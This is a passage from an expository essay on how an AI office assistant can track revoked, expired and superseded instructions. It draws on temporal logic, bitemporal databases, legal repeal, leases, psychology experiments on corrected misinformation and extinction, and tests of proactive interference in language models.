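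Suppose someone places a £700 order at noon on 29 June. The message of 1 March initiated f, and the only terminating event on the list is still a day and a half away, so f is not clipped and the order has to go to Priya. At noon on 1 July, the terminating event lies between the message and the present, so f is clipped and the rule no longer stands. No program had to run at midnight, and nobody had to delete anything. The list is the same on both days, so an auditor who asks in August whether the rule stood on 29 June will still get the answer yes.

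A revocation is another terminating event. If the manager withdraws the rule on 20 May, the assistant adds the withdrawal to the list. Under the test, the rule is then not in force on 29 June but is still in force on 15 May, so the £700 order placed without approval that day remains a breach.

The program concludes "not clipped" when it finds no terminating event in the list, so it treats the list as complete even when it isn't. Suppose the manager's email of 20 May sits in a spam folder until 3 June. On 25 May the assistant sends an order to Priya, which is correct given what it knows. After 3 June the list shows that the rule had ended five days before that order. The calculus in this form has only one timeline, so it cannot also show that the assistant had good reason to send the order.

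### When a fact held and when it was on record

Databases can keep a superseded fact without treating it as current by storing two periods for each fact. One is its valid time, when the fact is true in the world. The other is when the database treats the fact as current, which *Temporal Data Management* (Jensen and Snodgrass, 1999) calls "transaction time". Logically deleting a fact ends its transaction time without erasing it. A database that stores both periods is called bitemporal.

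Suppose that on 10 May the manager had more to report than the switch to Brook. Arden ran out of stock at the end of March, and Calder supplied the paper from 1 April until the switch, but nobody told the assistant. The supplier table now looks like this, where each period includes its first day and excludes its last:

| Row | Supplier | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
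|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arden | 1 March | Open | 1 March | 10 May |
| 2 | Arden | 1 March | 1 April | 10 May | Until changed |
| 3 | Calder | 1 April | 10 May | 10 May | Until changed |
| 4 | Brook | 10 May | Open | 10 May | Until changed |

Jensen and Snodgrass use "until changed" to mark an entry that is still part of the current database. On 10 May the assistant closed row 1 by filling in its last cell, and added the other three rows.

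In June someone asks, "Who was the supplier in April?" The assistant looks at the rows on record now, which are 2, 3 and 4, and picks the one valid in April, so the answer is Calder. If the question is "Who did we think it was in April?", the assistant looks at the rows that were on record in April. Row 1 is the only one, so the answer is Arden. Row 1 also explains why the assistant turned away a request at two o'clock on 3 April, when the office had already stopped buying from Arden.

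As Jensen and Snodgrass point out, the record time of "Arden is the supplier" is the valid time of another fact, "the database lists Arden as the supplier". A bitemporal database can fill in the dates of this second fact automatically, because record time only moves forward, never starts before the database existed and never runs past the present. Valid time has none of these properties, so a source outside the database has to supply it.

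The main example is a video shop. On 9 May 1997 a customer rents a tape due back on the 12th. The next day the customer extends the rental to the 13th, but returns the tape on the 16th. A shop that kept only the latest version of the rental period would lose the agreed date, which it needs to charge a late fee. The same applies to the email in the spam folder. The approval rule was valid until 20 May, but the assistant still had it on record as valid until 3 June. The order of 25 May didn't need Priya's approval, but the assistant was right to ask for it given what it had on record at the time.

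Storing the dates is easier than using them correctly. Jensen and Snodgrass show that listing who has rented which titles takes a few lines of the database language SQL when the tables hold only current information. Once both tables have start and end dates, a history of the same rentals takes 25 lines, because the query has to cover every way two periods can overlap. With a language extension they describe, the original query needs only one extra keyword. Agent memory stores have begun to record such dates. Zep, for example, attaches validity intervals to facts.

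### Ending a rule and undoing it

A rule's end date leaves open whether decisions people made while it was in force still stand. Governatori and Rotolo's two-part *Changing Legal Systems* (2008) describes two ways that legal systems remove a rule. Abrogation usually applies only from the time of removal and leaves the rule's earlier effects in place, while annulment removes the rule from the outset and cancels those effects too.

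An ordinary revocation is an abrogation. An annulment would be appropriate if someone discovered on 20 May that the office manager never had the power to impose the approval rule, because only the finance director can set spending limits.

| Event | Rule abrogated on 20 May | Rule annulled on 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| £700 order placed on 15 May without approval | Still a breach | Not a breach |
| £900 order that Priya refused in April | The refusal stands | The refusal has no basis, and someone should reconsider the order |
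| £700 order placed on 25 May | No approval needed | No approval needed |

Annulling the rule cannot make the £900 order arrive in April. Governatori and Rotolo explain that a retroactive change alters how the current version of the legal system treats the past, not the past itself. The assistant can only find the decisions that were based on the rule and bring them to someone who can correct them.

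Each rule in this model has two times. The expression (r: A ⇒ B)ᵗ@t′ means that, in the version of the legal system dated t′, rule r is in force at time t and normally lets one conclude B from A. The version date works much like record time, and the time in force works like valid time. In the model's tax example, a rule in force from 1 January sets a top rate of 50% for anyone whose taxable income exceeds $100,000. On 15 February the legislature changes the rate to 30%. An employee over the threshold who files on 20 January gets the 50% rate, while one with the same income who files after 15 February gets 30%, because the rate depends on which rule is in force when someone works out the tax.

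Abrogation replaces the content of rule r with a "void" rule, which stays in the system but can no longer produce effects. Annulment replaces the content with an "empty" rule, which amounts to removing r from the current version of the system, though earlier versions still contain it.

The harder part is tracing what followed from an annulled rule. Governatori and Rotolo work through a system of four rules, which the office example fits exactly:

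1. If an order is over £500, it needs approval.
2. If an order needs approval and nobody approved it, there was a breach.
3. If there was a breach, the purchasing card is suspended.
4. If someone reports the card lost, the card is suspended.

Someone placed a £700 order without approval, and someone reported the card lost. If the manager abrogates rule 1, the new version keeps all the earlier conclusions: the order needed approval, there was a breach, and the card is suspended.

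Annulling rule 1 removes the conclusion that the order needed approval. That alone would leave the breach in place, because rule 2 is still in the system and its premises held when someone applied it. So the method marks rule 1's conclusion as "annulled" and passes the marker down to whatever depended on that conclusion. The marker cancels the breach but not the suspension, which rule 4 supports independently. Doyle's truth maintenance system would reach the same result, since the suspension has a second valid justification.

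They chose this design after AGM-style contraction gave absurd results. In one attempt, annulling a rule meant giving up its conclusion and everything that followed from it. Applied to the office, this would have lifted the suspension even though the card was missing. In another, the theory contained the fact that Nino has a high income and the rule that high earners pay the top rate. Contracting by the fact left a single rule, that everyone pays the top rate whatever they earn. The operation satisfied all the AGM postulates but failed because it worked on the legal system's conclusions without regard to which rules had produced them. Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, later took a milder view and showed that revising a base of explicit rules can, under some restrictions, capture significant aspects of both kinds of repeal.

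The legal categories are also less distinct than the table suggests. In Governatori and Rotolo's example, a 2006 rule classes anyone with an income below €5,000 as needy, and another gives needy people a free council house. In 2007 the legislature lowers the threshold to €3,000 and grants needy people medical aid. If it also abrogates the old threshold retroactively, jurists may argue that someone with an income of €4,000 keeps the house but cannot use the old classification to claim medical aid. On this view, the old rule's direct effect (the classification) ends, but an indirect effect (the house) survives. An abrogation can block some past effects in this way, but if it blocked all of them, it would be an annulment.

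An assistant's choice between the two resembles the choice between update and revision. "Forget the approval rule" could mean that the rule has ended, which is abrogation, or that it should never have applied. Abrogation is the better default because it leaves the past unchanged, and a manager who also wants to excuse the order of 15 May can say so.

### What comes back when a ban ends

Suppose the manager forbids the assistant in April to order envelopes from a firm called Dale, then lifts the ban on 20 May. The assistant is now allowed to use Dale, but nobody has told it to. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority explains the difference between being allowed to do something and being told to do it.

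Raz called ordinary reasons for or against an act "first-order reasons". Dale's envelopes cost £40 less, which is a reason to buy them, and its last delivery came a week late, which is a reason not to. He argued that there are also exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In a passage quoted in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (2024), he held that a mandatory norm most commonly gives both kinds at once. *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons* (Moreso, 2024) uses Raz's term "protected reason" for the combination. The ban on Dale is a reason not to order from Dale, and it also excludes reasons in favour of ordering, such as the price.

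Excluding a reason differs from outweighing it. If the ban were only a weighty reason against Dale, a large enough discount would outweigh it. Exclusion also differs from what Piller (2006), in *Kinds of Practical Reasons*, calls undermining. The £40 saving would be undermined as a reason if it turned out to be a misprint, but under the ban the saving is still real. Areias (2022), in *Getting Exclusionary Reasons Right*, explains that for Raz an excluded reason still supports the act but is no longer a reason to act on.

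Raz gives the example of Colin, who promises his wife to consider only their son's interests in decisions about the boy's education. Suppose the son's interests favour a private school, but all the reasons together, including the cost to Colin and his wife, favour a public one. The promise excludes the cost, so Colin should choose the private school. If his wife released him from the promise, the cost would count again. She would not be telling him to choose the public school, even though the balance of reasons would favour it.

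The envelopes work the same way. Suppose the assistant scores the saving from using Dale at +4 and the risk of a late delivery at −6. After 20 May, an urgent order from Dale scores −2, so the assistant should buy elsewhere. If the order can wait, lateness doesn't matter, so the score is +4 and Dale is the better choice. While the ban stood, the assistant could not order from Dale whatever the score. An assistant that treated the end of the ban as a command to use Dale would place both orders with Dale.

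Philosophers dispute whether exclusionary reasons exist. Piller argues that a different kind of reason, one that concerns attitudes, explains Raz's cases equally well. Moreso admires the theory but doubts some of it. The dispute doesn't change the result for Dale, because even if the ban was just a very strong first-order reason, lifting it removes that reason and leaves the price and the late deliveries to be compared.

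The assistant should keep Dale's price list during the ban, since it will need the prices if the ban ends. Lifting one ban doesn't lift the others. If a separate rule limits the office to approved suppliers and Dale isn't one, the assistant still may not order from Dale after the ban ends.

### Dormant and revoked instructions

A dormant rule, such as the approval rule when an order comes to £300, can apply again without being reissued, whereas a revoked rule can apply again only if someone with the authority to reissue it does so. An assistant that treats a revoked rule as dormant will keep sending large orders to Priya after 20 May.

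Governatori and Rotolo separate three dates: when a norm is usable, when it produces its legal effects, and when the conditions for applying it hold. A change to one need not affect the others. They also describe a rule that stops and resumes applying several times a week. In January 2007, water restrictions in South East Queensland forbade people to water their gardens, but allowed odd-numbered houses to do so on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, and even-numbered houses on Wednesdays, Fridays and Sundays. The permission for odd-numbered houses overrides the general ban on Tuesday but not on Wednesday, although nobody has repealed or reissued either rule in between.

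The assistant has to check such a condition when it acts. Suppose it drafts an order for £480 at ten in the morning and finds that the approval rule doesn't apply. At two o'clock a colleague adds a box of folders, which brings the total to £530. If the assistant saved the morning's conclusion as "no approval needed", it will place the order without asking Priya, even though the rule now applies. Storing the rule and applying it again just before placing the order avoids the problem.

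### Authority that lapses unless renewed

An instruction with no end date stays in force until someone revokes it, which is risky if the revocation may not arrive. Distributed computer systems had the same problem with copies of files, and one solution was the lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period.

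In their setting, a server holds the original of each file, and workstations keep local copies to save time. A copy becomes stale if someone changes the original. So the server gives each copy a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which nobody can change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation reopens the file within that time, it can use its copy without contacting the server. After that, it has to check with the server first. Before installing a new version of the file, the server requests approval from every workstation that holds a lease. If one of them has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits until that lease expires and then makes the change.

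Gray and Cheriton compare this with the revised Andrew file system, in which a copy in effect had an infinite lease and the server notified workstations of changes. If a notice could not get through, the server made the change anyway, and the workstation could keep using a stale copy until it next contacted the server, which it did at least every ten minutes. An instruction that stands until revoked has the same weakness, usually without a regular check to limit how long the error lasts.

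Frequent renewal added little traffic. With a lease term of zero, where a workstation checks at every use, keeping copies consistent took up 30% of the server's traffic. When workstations shared no files, a ten-second lease cut this consistency traffic by 90% and left total traffic only 4.5% higher than with an infinite lease. These figures come from a mathematical model and a short trace of one workstation's activity, so they are a better guide to the general trade-off than to its size in other systems. The workstation also read files far more often than anyone changed them, which is when a lease helps most.

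A lease joins a permission to a prohibition. The workstation may use its copy, and the server may not change the original without approval. For safety, the permission has to end first. If the server grants a term of tₛ, the workstation can rely on its copy only for

t_c = max(0, tₛ − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

where m_prop is the time a message takes to travel, m_proc is the time each machine takes to process it, and ε allows for differences between their clocks. Clock errors therefore matter in one direction. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the server may change the file while the workstation still trusts its copy. The opposite errors only cause extra messages.

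### Which default is safer

The same reasoning applies to instructions given to an assistant. Permissions usually fail more safely if they lapse unless renewed. Suppose the manager lets the assistant spend up to £2,000 on a company card without asking. If the permission stands until revoked and the revocation gets lost, the assistant spends money without authorization. If it instead lapses every Friday unless the manager renews it, a lost renewal makes the assistant stop and ask.

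Prohibitions, unlike permissions, should usually stand until someone revokes them. Suppose the manager bans orders from Dale because of suspected fraud. If the ban lapses every Friday unless renewed, a lost renewal may lead the assistant to pay a fraudster. If the ban stands until revoked, a lost revocation means the office misses some cheap envelopes. For both permissions and prohibitions, the default when no message arrives should be the one that allows the assistant to do less.

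This holds only where wrongly doing nothing is safer than wrongly acting. An assistant with permission to restart the cooling in a server room should not lose that permission during a heatwave because the manager is on holiday. A ban on opening a fire door during building work should not stay in force after the work ends because someone forgot to lift it. The choice should depend on which error would do more harm, and whether an instruction is a permission or a prohibition is only a rough guide to that.

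Lapsing also fails more often than revocation. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and nobody notices or resends the lost ones. A permission that needs weekly renewal then has a 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%, chance of lapsing by accident at least once in a year, while a single revocation message has a 1% chance of getting lost. Weekly renewal is still worthwhile if the office can fix an interruption with a phone call but could lose thousands to an unauthorised payment.

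The approval rule in effect bans the assistant from placing large orders alone, and this safeguard ends on 1 July unless the manager extends it. The manager chose that date, and the assistant should respect it. It would be sensible for the assistant to ask in the last week of June whether the manager wants to extend the rule, but the rule still ends if the manager doesn't reply.

### A minimal record

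Eight fields are enough to apply most of this to a stored instruction. The table shows the approval rule before and after its revocation on 20 May.

| Field | On 2 March | On 21 May |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Send the order to Priya for approval | Unchanged |
| Issuer | Office manager | Unchanged |
| Scope | Orders that the assistant places for the office | Unchanged |
| Condition | The total is over £500 | Unchanged |
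| Start | 1 March | Unchanged |
| End | 1 July | 20 May |
| Status | Standing | Revoked |
| Replaced by | Nothing | Nothing |

The store keeps both versions with their record times, so the original end date is not lost. The revocation gets its own record, which names its issuer. Before changing anything, the assistant checks that this issuer had the right to revoke the rule. An email from a Brook salesman would fail the check and leave the end date at 1 July.

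A record r is in force for an action x at time t if all four of these hold:

- The status of r is not "annulled".
- start(r) ≤ t < end(r).
- x falls within the scope of r.
- The condition of r is true of x at time t.

The assistant works out whether a rule is "expired" or "dormant" from the date and the condition each time, rather than storing either as a status, because a rule can become either without any message arriving. For the £700 order of 15 May, the test gives "in force" even though the rule is now marked "revoked", because that date falls between the rule's start and its new end. A program that skipped every revoked record would miss the breach. Ordinary code can run the test before each order, which is useful because language models do not reliably drop a revoked instruction on their own.

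The last field, "replaced by", matters when one instruction replaces another. Suppose the manager raises the limit to £800 on 1 June instead of revoking the rule. The old record then gets an end date of 1 June, the status "superseded", and a "replaced by" link to the new record. If the manager abrogates the £800 rule on 10 June, the £500 rule doesn't come back, because its end date still stands. If the manager annuls the £800 rule instead, the annulment also cancels its effects, including the replacement, so the £500 rule should return with its original end date. A careful assistant would confirm which the manager meant, since people seldom think about this distinction when they change a spending limit.

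Some instructions don't specify their end precisely enough for the assistant to record it. Suppose the manager had written, "Until the refurbishment project is finished, send any order over £500 to Priya." The builders leave on 12 June, the last invoice is due on 3 July, and a cupboard door still needs replacing. The event calculus can represent "the project finishes" as a terminating event, but it doesn't determine which of these events counts as finishing. That depends on why the manager wanted the rule. If the aim was to control spending while large bills were coming in, the rule should last until the final invoice. If Priya was only standing in while the manager supervised the builders, it ended on 12 June.

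When a £700 order comes up on 20 June, the assistant should leave the end date open and send the order to Priya, since an unnecessary approval does less harm than an unauthorised purchase. It should also ask the manager which event counts as the end of the project and record the answer.

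## Experiments on people and animals: corrected information and extinguished responses

A program that checks a rule's status and dates before every order will not apply a revoked rule by accident. People and animals, however, can remember that something is false or has stopped happening and still act on the old information. A memory can also stop affecting behaviour for a while and then affect it again, which shows that it was still stored in the meantime.

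### The warehouse fire

The best-known experiments on corrected information are in Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). The continued influence effect is the influence that false information keeps after a correction. American psychology students read a booklet of short messages about a warehouse fire, which may have started with a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. One group then read that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. In a later message, a police investigator corrected this and said the closet had been empty. The control group read from the start that the closet was empty. All the students then answered questions about the facts of the story, such as what business the firm was in, and questions that required an inference, such as where the explosions had probably happened.

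The design resembles the two-histories test. Both groups finished with the same information about the closet, so they should have explained the fire in the same way. They remembered the story about equally well, but the group that had read about the paint and gas mentioned them more often in its explanations. The average number of mentions differed between the groups by about 1.5 standard deviations, a large effect.

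Few of these errors come from people forgetting the correction. In a later study using the same story, *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, 65% of the participants who read a plain correction acknowledged it when asked but still referred to the false detail at least once. The figure was 81% when the correction also explained that the first report was an error, and 50% when it explained that the report was a lie. At most 12% of any group failed to recall the correction. In a second story, about a van crash, only 18% to 25% acknowledged the correction and still used the false detail.

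These percentages probably overstate the influence of the false detail, because a reader may think of paint or gas even without the false message. Measuring how much the message added requires a control group. In *I know It's false*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) made this comparison by repeating the original experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six inference questions, participants divided ten points among four answers according to how plausible they seemed, and one of the four always relied on the false detail. The group that had read the false message gave these answers an average of 21.7 points out of 60, and the control group gave them 15.8. An even split would have given 15, so on average the control group neither favoured nor avoided the false explanation.

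The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the original effect. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.29. Laurent and colleagues describe the average effect in the wider literature as small and variable, citing a 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky. They also cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy, which found that corrections moderately reduce belief in false information. So corrections help, but the false information usually keeps some influence.

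The wording of the control condition can determine the result. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2019) reports two experiments that found no difference between the groups. However, the control group had read that a closet "reportedly" containing paint and gas had been empty, so it had heard about both. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that the mention alone had influenced the control group. Laurent and colleagues object that the correction may instead have worked. The experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because a denial that names the false detail also puts it in the reader's mind.

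### Why a correction fails

Psychologists at first blamed incomplete editing, which Johnson and Seifert describe in *Memory and Discredited Information*. According to this account, someone who reads about the gas cylinders draws conclusions, such as that negligence caused the fire, and then fails to find and withdraw all of them when the correction arrives. The office assistant makes the same mistake if it drops Arden but keeps the noon deadline.

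Johnson and Seifert's first two experiments count against this explanation. Some participants read the correction immediately after the false detail, when they had presumably drawn few conclusions from it. They still made as many inferences based on the false detail as those who read the correction later. This suggests the readers were drawing new conclusions from a detail they knew to be false, not just keeping old ones. A truth maintenance system cannot make this error, because a node that is OUT cannot support a new conclusion.

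Two explanations remain. One is that people fail to retrieve the correction when they need it. Both the false detail and the correction stay in memory, but a question about the explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, while remembering the correction takes effort. Ecker and colleagues (2011) found that repeating a correction reduces the effect, which fits this explanation because repetition should make the correction easier to retrieve. The explanation is also compatible with the finding that most people can recall the correction when asked, because asking about the correction prompts them to retrieve it in a way that asking about the explosions does not.

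The other explanation is that people fail to fit the correction into their model of the event. A short circuit beside gas cylinders explains the explosions. A reader who accepts that the closet was empty loses that explanation and gets no other, so the reader is tempted to keep using the old model. The best evidence for this is that Johnson and Seifert could reduce the effect by supplying another cause. Evidence of arson, for example, would explain the fire without gas cylinders.

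The two explanations are compatible. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes a theory of knowledge revision that includes both. In this theory, old and new information must first be active in memory at the same time so that the reader can connect them. They then compete to influence the reader's answer. An alternative cause could help at both stages, because it completes the reader's mental model and is easier to recall than a bare denial. The benefit of an alternative cause is therefore weaker evidence against the retrieval explanation than it first appears.

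People may keep relying on corrected information partly because they doubt the correction. Those who believe a retraction less rely more on the information it withdraws. But doubt cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect is also substantial for retractions that people rate as highly credible.

### Extinction and the return of fear

The warehouse readers received a correction in words, but an animal has to learn from experience that a signal no longer predicts an outcome. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone just before a mild shock, and after several pairings it freezes whenever it hears the tone. The experimenter then plays the tone many times without the shock until the freezing fades, a process called extinction.

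An influential theory, the Rescorla-Wagner model, treats learning as a change in one number, V, the strength of the association between tone and shock. With a single signal, each trial changes V as follows:

V ← V + a(λ − V)

Here a is the learning rate, and λ is 1 if the shock occurs and 0 if it does not. With a learning rate of 0.5, five pairings raise V from 0 to 0.97, and five tones without a shock lower it to 0.03. This is close to the value for a rat that has never heard the tone, so in this model extinction is unlearning.

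*The computational nature of memory modification* reports wide agreement that this is wrong. A response can return after extinction even though the animal has had no further pairings of tone and shock. There are three main ways this can happen:

- In spontaneous recovery, the response returns after time has passed. Pavlov observed this in the 1920s and concluded that extinction inhibits a response without erasing what the animal learned.
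- In reinstatement, the animal receives the shock alone, and the tone then frightens it again. Bouton (2006) reports that this depends on where the shocks occur. Shocks in a place unrelated to the test do not bring the response back, and neither do shocks in the test cage if the rat afterwards spends long enough there without any.
- In renewal, the response returns when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened.

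*Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning* describes the standard renewal experiment. An animal first learns in context A, such as one cage, that a tone predicts a shock. The experimenter then moves it to context B, such as another cage, and plays the tone alone until its response to the tone fades. When the animal returns to context A and hears the tone, the response reappears.

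In this ABA design, the animal may fear cage A itself because it received shocks there. Two other designs avoid this problem by testing the animal in a cage where it has never been shocked. In ABC renewal, the test takes place in a third cage. In AAB renewal, the animal learns the association and loses the response in A, and is then tested in B. The response can still return in both designs. AAB renewal was harder to establish than the other two forms. Two early experiments with rats did not find it, but neither was a good test. In one, an equipment failure left only four animals in a group that could have shown it.

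Bouton explains renewal as competition between two memories. During extinction the rat keeps the memory that the tone predicts a shock and forms a second memory that the tone predicts nothing. The second memory depends much more on context than the first, so in a new cage the rat tends to fall back on what it learned first, as if extinction were a local exception to a general rule. According to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, a 2025 study, experimenters have found renewal in humans, rodents and pigeons, with both rewards and unpleasant outcomes.

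*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* offers another account, in which the place where extinction happens acquires an inhibitory strength that suppresses the response and decays over time. This account predicts that spontaneous recovery should be weaker if the test takes place somewhere else, which Bouton's account does not obviously predict. The prediction had apparently not been tested before, and the paper proposed an experiment to test it. In both accounts, the original association survives extinction.

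The three kinds of recovery may not share a mechanism. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf*, a study of ageing mice, cites evidence from brain lesions. Damage to the fornix, a bundle of nerve fibres, can abolish reinstatement and leave the other two intact, whereas damage to the hippocampus can abolish renewal and leave reinstatement intact. If similar behaviour can have different causes within one brain, similar behaviour in a rat and a language model is poor evidence of a shared cause. A model that returns to an old supplier's name in a new conversation may appear to show renewal, but only experiments on the model can establish the cause.

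The response may be correct when it returns. The tone did predict a shock in cage A, and nothing in cage B showed that it had stopped doing so in A. An extinguished association is therefore more like a dormant instruction than a corrected error, since it may be right to act on it again when the old conditions return. The returning response causes trouble when the context changes but the danger has not come back. For example, someone who loses a fear of spiders in a therapist's office may find that it returns at home.

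### Forgetting on instruction

Unlike the warehouse readers and the rats, people in directed-forgetting experiments try to forget what they have just learned, because the experimenter tells them to. Older material usually makes newer material harder to recall, an effect called proactive interference, which researchers have also measured in language models. Bjork (1970), in *Positive Forgetting*, found that an instruction to forget could remove this effect completely.

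*The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition*, a 2021 review, describes the usual method. People study a list of words, and the experimenter then tells half the people to forget the list and the other half to remember it. Everyone then studies a second list and tries to recall both. The people told to forget the first list recall less of it and more of the second than the others do, so the instruction seems to work.

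Indirect tests give a different result. Bjork and Bjork (1996) report clear evidence that the forgotten words remain in memory. In one test, people fill in the missing letters of a word, which is easier if they have seen the word recently. Words they had tried to forget helped them as much as words they had tried to remember. *Retrieval Intention Modulates the Effects of Directed Forgetting Instructions on Recollection*, in which people were told word by word what to remember and what to forget, also found no difference on an indirect test. But accuracy was about 97% for both kinds of word, which left little room for a difference.

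Forgetting can even increase the influence of old information. Bjork and Bjork (2003) showed this in *Intentional Forgetting Can Increase, Not Decrease, Residual Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information*, using a method that Larry Jacoby and colleagues had used in 1989. Jacoby's participants read out a list of non-famous names and later judged whether various names were famous. On the same day, they mistook 12% of the listed names for famous ones, compared with 21% of unfamiliar names. A day later, the figures were 16% and 8%. On the first day, participants could rule out a name by remembering where they had seen it. By the next day, they had often forgotten the list, but the names still felt familiar, and they mistook this familiarity for fame.

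Bjork and Bjork produced the same kind of error with an instruction to forget. Participants studied 24 names of unknown people. The experimenter told half of them that he had shown them the wrong list and that they should forget it. The rest had to remember it. Everyone then studied a list of slightly famous people and, after a short break, took the fame test. Before the test, the experimenter reminded them that nobody on the first list was famous. The table shows the percentage of each kind of name that participants judged famous in the first experiment.

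| Name in the fame test | Group that had to forget | Group that had to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown person, on the first list | 52% | 36% |
| Unknown person, not seen before | 21% | 19% |
| Famous person, not seen before | 42% | 51% |

Only the first row shows a statistically reliable difference between the groups. The people who had tried to forget the unknown names judged those names famous more often than new names of people who really were famous. A second experiment with 48 new participants gave the same pattern, with 46% for the group that had to forget and 27% for the group that had to remember. Participants in this experiment also reported whether they had seen each name earlier in the session. Those who had tried to forget failed to recognise names more often, and also seemed to place them on the wrong list more often.

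One explanation is that the instruction affects people's memory of the situation in which they learned the list, not their memory of the words. *Reconsidering unconscious persistence* discusses this idea, partly because a different technique gives a different result. When people repeatedly stop themselves from recalling a particular item, its indirect effects shrink as well. If the explanation is right, telling people to forget a whole list damages their memory of where the words came from but leaves the words in place. A superseded record has to keep its source, because people can discount a familiar name only if they remember where it came from.

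Bjork and Bjork suggest that judges may cause a similar problem when they tell jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence. They did not test this. Their participants judged names rather than guilt, and a trial is much harder to forget than a list of strangers' names.

### Information stored under a tag

The fame experiments suggest that a mind can safely hold discredited information only if it also keeps track of the source. In *Consider the Source*, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) propose that human minds have a general system for this, which they call a scope syntax. It tags some stored information with its source, time, place and other limits, and these tags restrict which inferences can use it.

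Cosmides and Tooby start from a simpler mind, which treats everything it stores as true. It has no use for false beliefs, so it doesn't label any as "true". When something changes, the new information overwrites the old. They think this is how animal minds began and that it is still the default in people. They call information "architecturally true" if it can move freely through the mind and combine with anything else there.

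A tag restricts how information can be used without erasing it. One of their examples is "It is no longer true that". In the office, this tag would be attached to "Arden supplies our paper". A person can still infer from the tagged statement that, if Arden supplied the paper, orders closed at noon. But the conclusion stays under the same tag, so neither it nor the statement can guide an order today. De Kleer's labels limit a conclusion in a similar way.

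A tag can also come off when evidence confirms a supposition. Someone who supposes that a friend has betrayed them can explore what would follow without believing any of it. If the betrayal is then confirmed, those conclusions become ordinary beliefs. Conversely, a person who starts to doubt a belief can add a tag, demoting it to "it appears that". In an example from Cosmides and Tooby, a colleague, Eve, tells you damaging stories about another colleague, Adam, and you later learn that she has been stalking him since he ended their relationship. If you remember which stories came from her, you can reconsider your opinion of Adam without discarding what you saw for yourself.

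Tags take effort to maintain, so Cosmides and Tooby expect them to fade once a fact seems well established. Few people remember who told them that apples are edible. Without tags, people cannot find and correct everything they once inferred from a bad source. Cosmides and Tooby therefore think that our minds contain many such errors, which fits Harman's view that people rarely remember the grounds for their beliefs.

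The most direct evidence Cosmides and Tooby cite comes from experiments on reading. Potts, St. John and Kirson (1989) gave people a story about unfamiliar wildlife, telling half of them that reference books confirmed the information and the other half that most of it was invented. When a later test directed people to the story, those who thought it was fiction verified statements from it faster. When the test directed them to facts about the real world, those who thought the story was true were slightly faster. Cosmides and Tooby infer that people store fiction separately and mark it with its source. The result fits that idea, but it also fits a single store in which invented facts have stronger links to the story they came from.

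Brain damage provides further evidence that people can lose a tag and keep the content. Damage to the frontal lobes can leave people able to remember a fact but not where they learned it. After surgery on another part of the brain, the cingulate, one patient vividly imagined having tea with his wife and briefly believed it had happened. He corrected himself by reasoning that she had not visited that day. Cosmides and Tooby think schizophrenia damages the tagging system, so they predicted that people with it would tend to store false information as true. They then found published studies in which patients made more errors than other people when judging general statements, and usually erred by accepting false ones. But schizophrenia affects many abilities that such a task requires, which weakens this evidence.

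The continued influence effect is a problem for the proposal. If readers of the warehouse story had tagged the detail about the gas cylinders as false, they should not have used it to explain the fire. Cosmides and Tooby could reply that these readers never attached the tag, or that they failed to retrieve it along with the detail. Either reply would save the theory, but unless researchers can detect tags independently, the theory could explain any result.

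## Experiments on language models given an old fact and a newer one

Experiments on language models can help distinguish a model that has lost the newer fact from one that still has it but answers with the older one. Researchers control every word a model reads before a question, and in some models they can also measure internal activity while the model answers. Psychologists, by contrast, cannot directly observe whether a reader still remembers a correction.

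### The overwriting test

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, based their experiments on psychological tests of proactive interference. The model reads a stream of pairs, each made up of a key and a value. A key is a category, such as "landform", and a value is an item in it, such as "valley". Each key comes up repeatedly with a new value, which replaces the one before. A very short stream for the office might look like this:

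- paper: Arden
- toner: Hale
- paper: Calder
- toner: Finch
- paper: Brook

The model then has to give the current value of each key, which is Brook for paper and Finch for toner. The instructions describe this task in advance, listing the keys and explaining that their values will keep changing.

The full test had 46 keys, with between 3 and 400 values for each. Each doubling of the number of values lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Medium-sized and large models answered perfectly when each key had few values. At 400 values per key, the large models still did fairly well, while all except one of the medium-sized models scored 0%. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion weights and included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3. Testing ended on 5 May 2025, so these models are now old.

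Wang and Sun also kept the length of the stream fixed and changed only how many keys the model had to report. Accuracy fell in much the same way, so the length of the text does not explain the decline. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when reporting two keys, but its accuracy was below 5% when reporting all 46. The main result therefore applies to a model that must report dozens of changing facts at once, which is much harder than an assistant's task of naming only its current paper supplier.

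When each key had only a few values, a wrong answer was usually a value that came shortly before the current one. As the number of values per key grew, the wrong answers came from further back in the stream. With the most values per key, models often gave one of the earliest values or a word that had never appeared. As updates accumulated, an office assistant that failed this way would first answer Calder, then Arden, and eventually make up a supplier.

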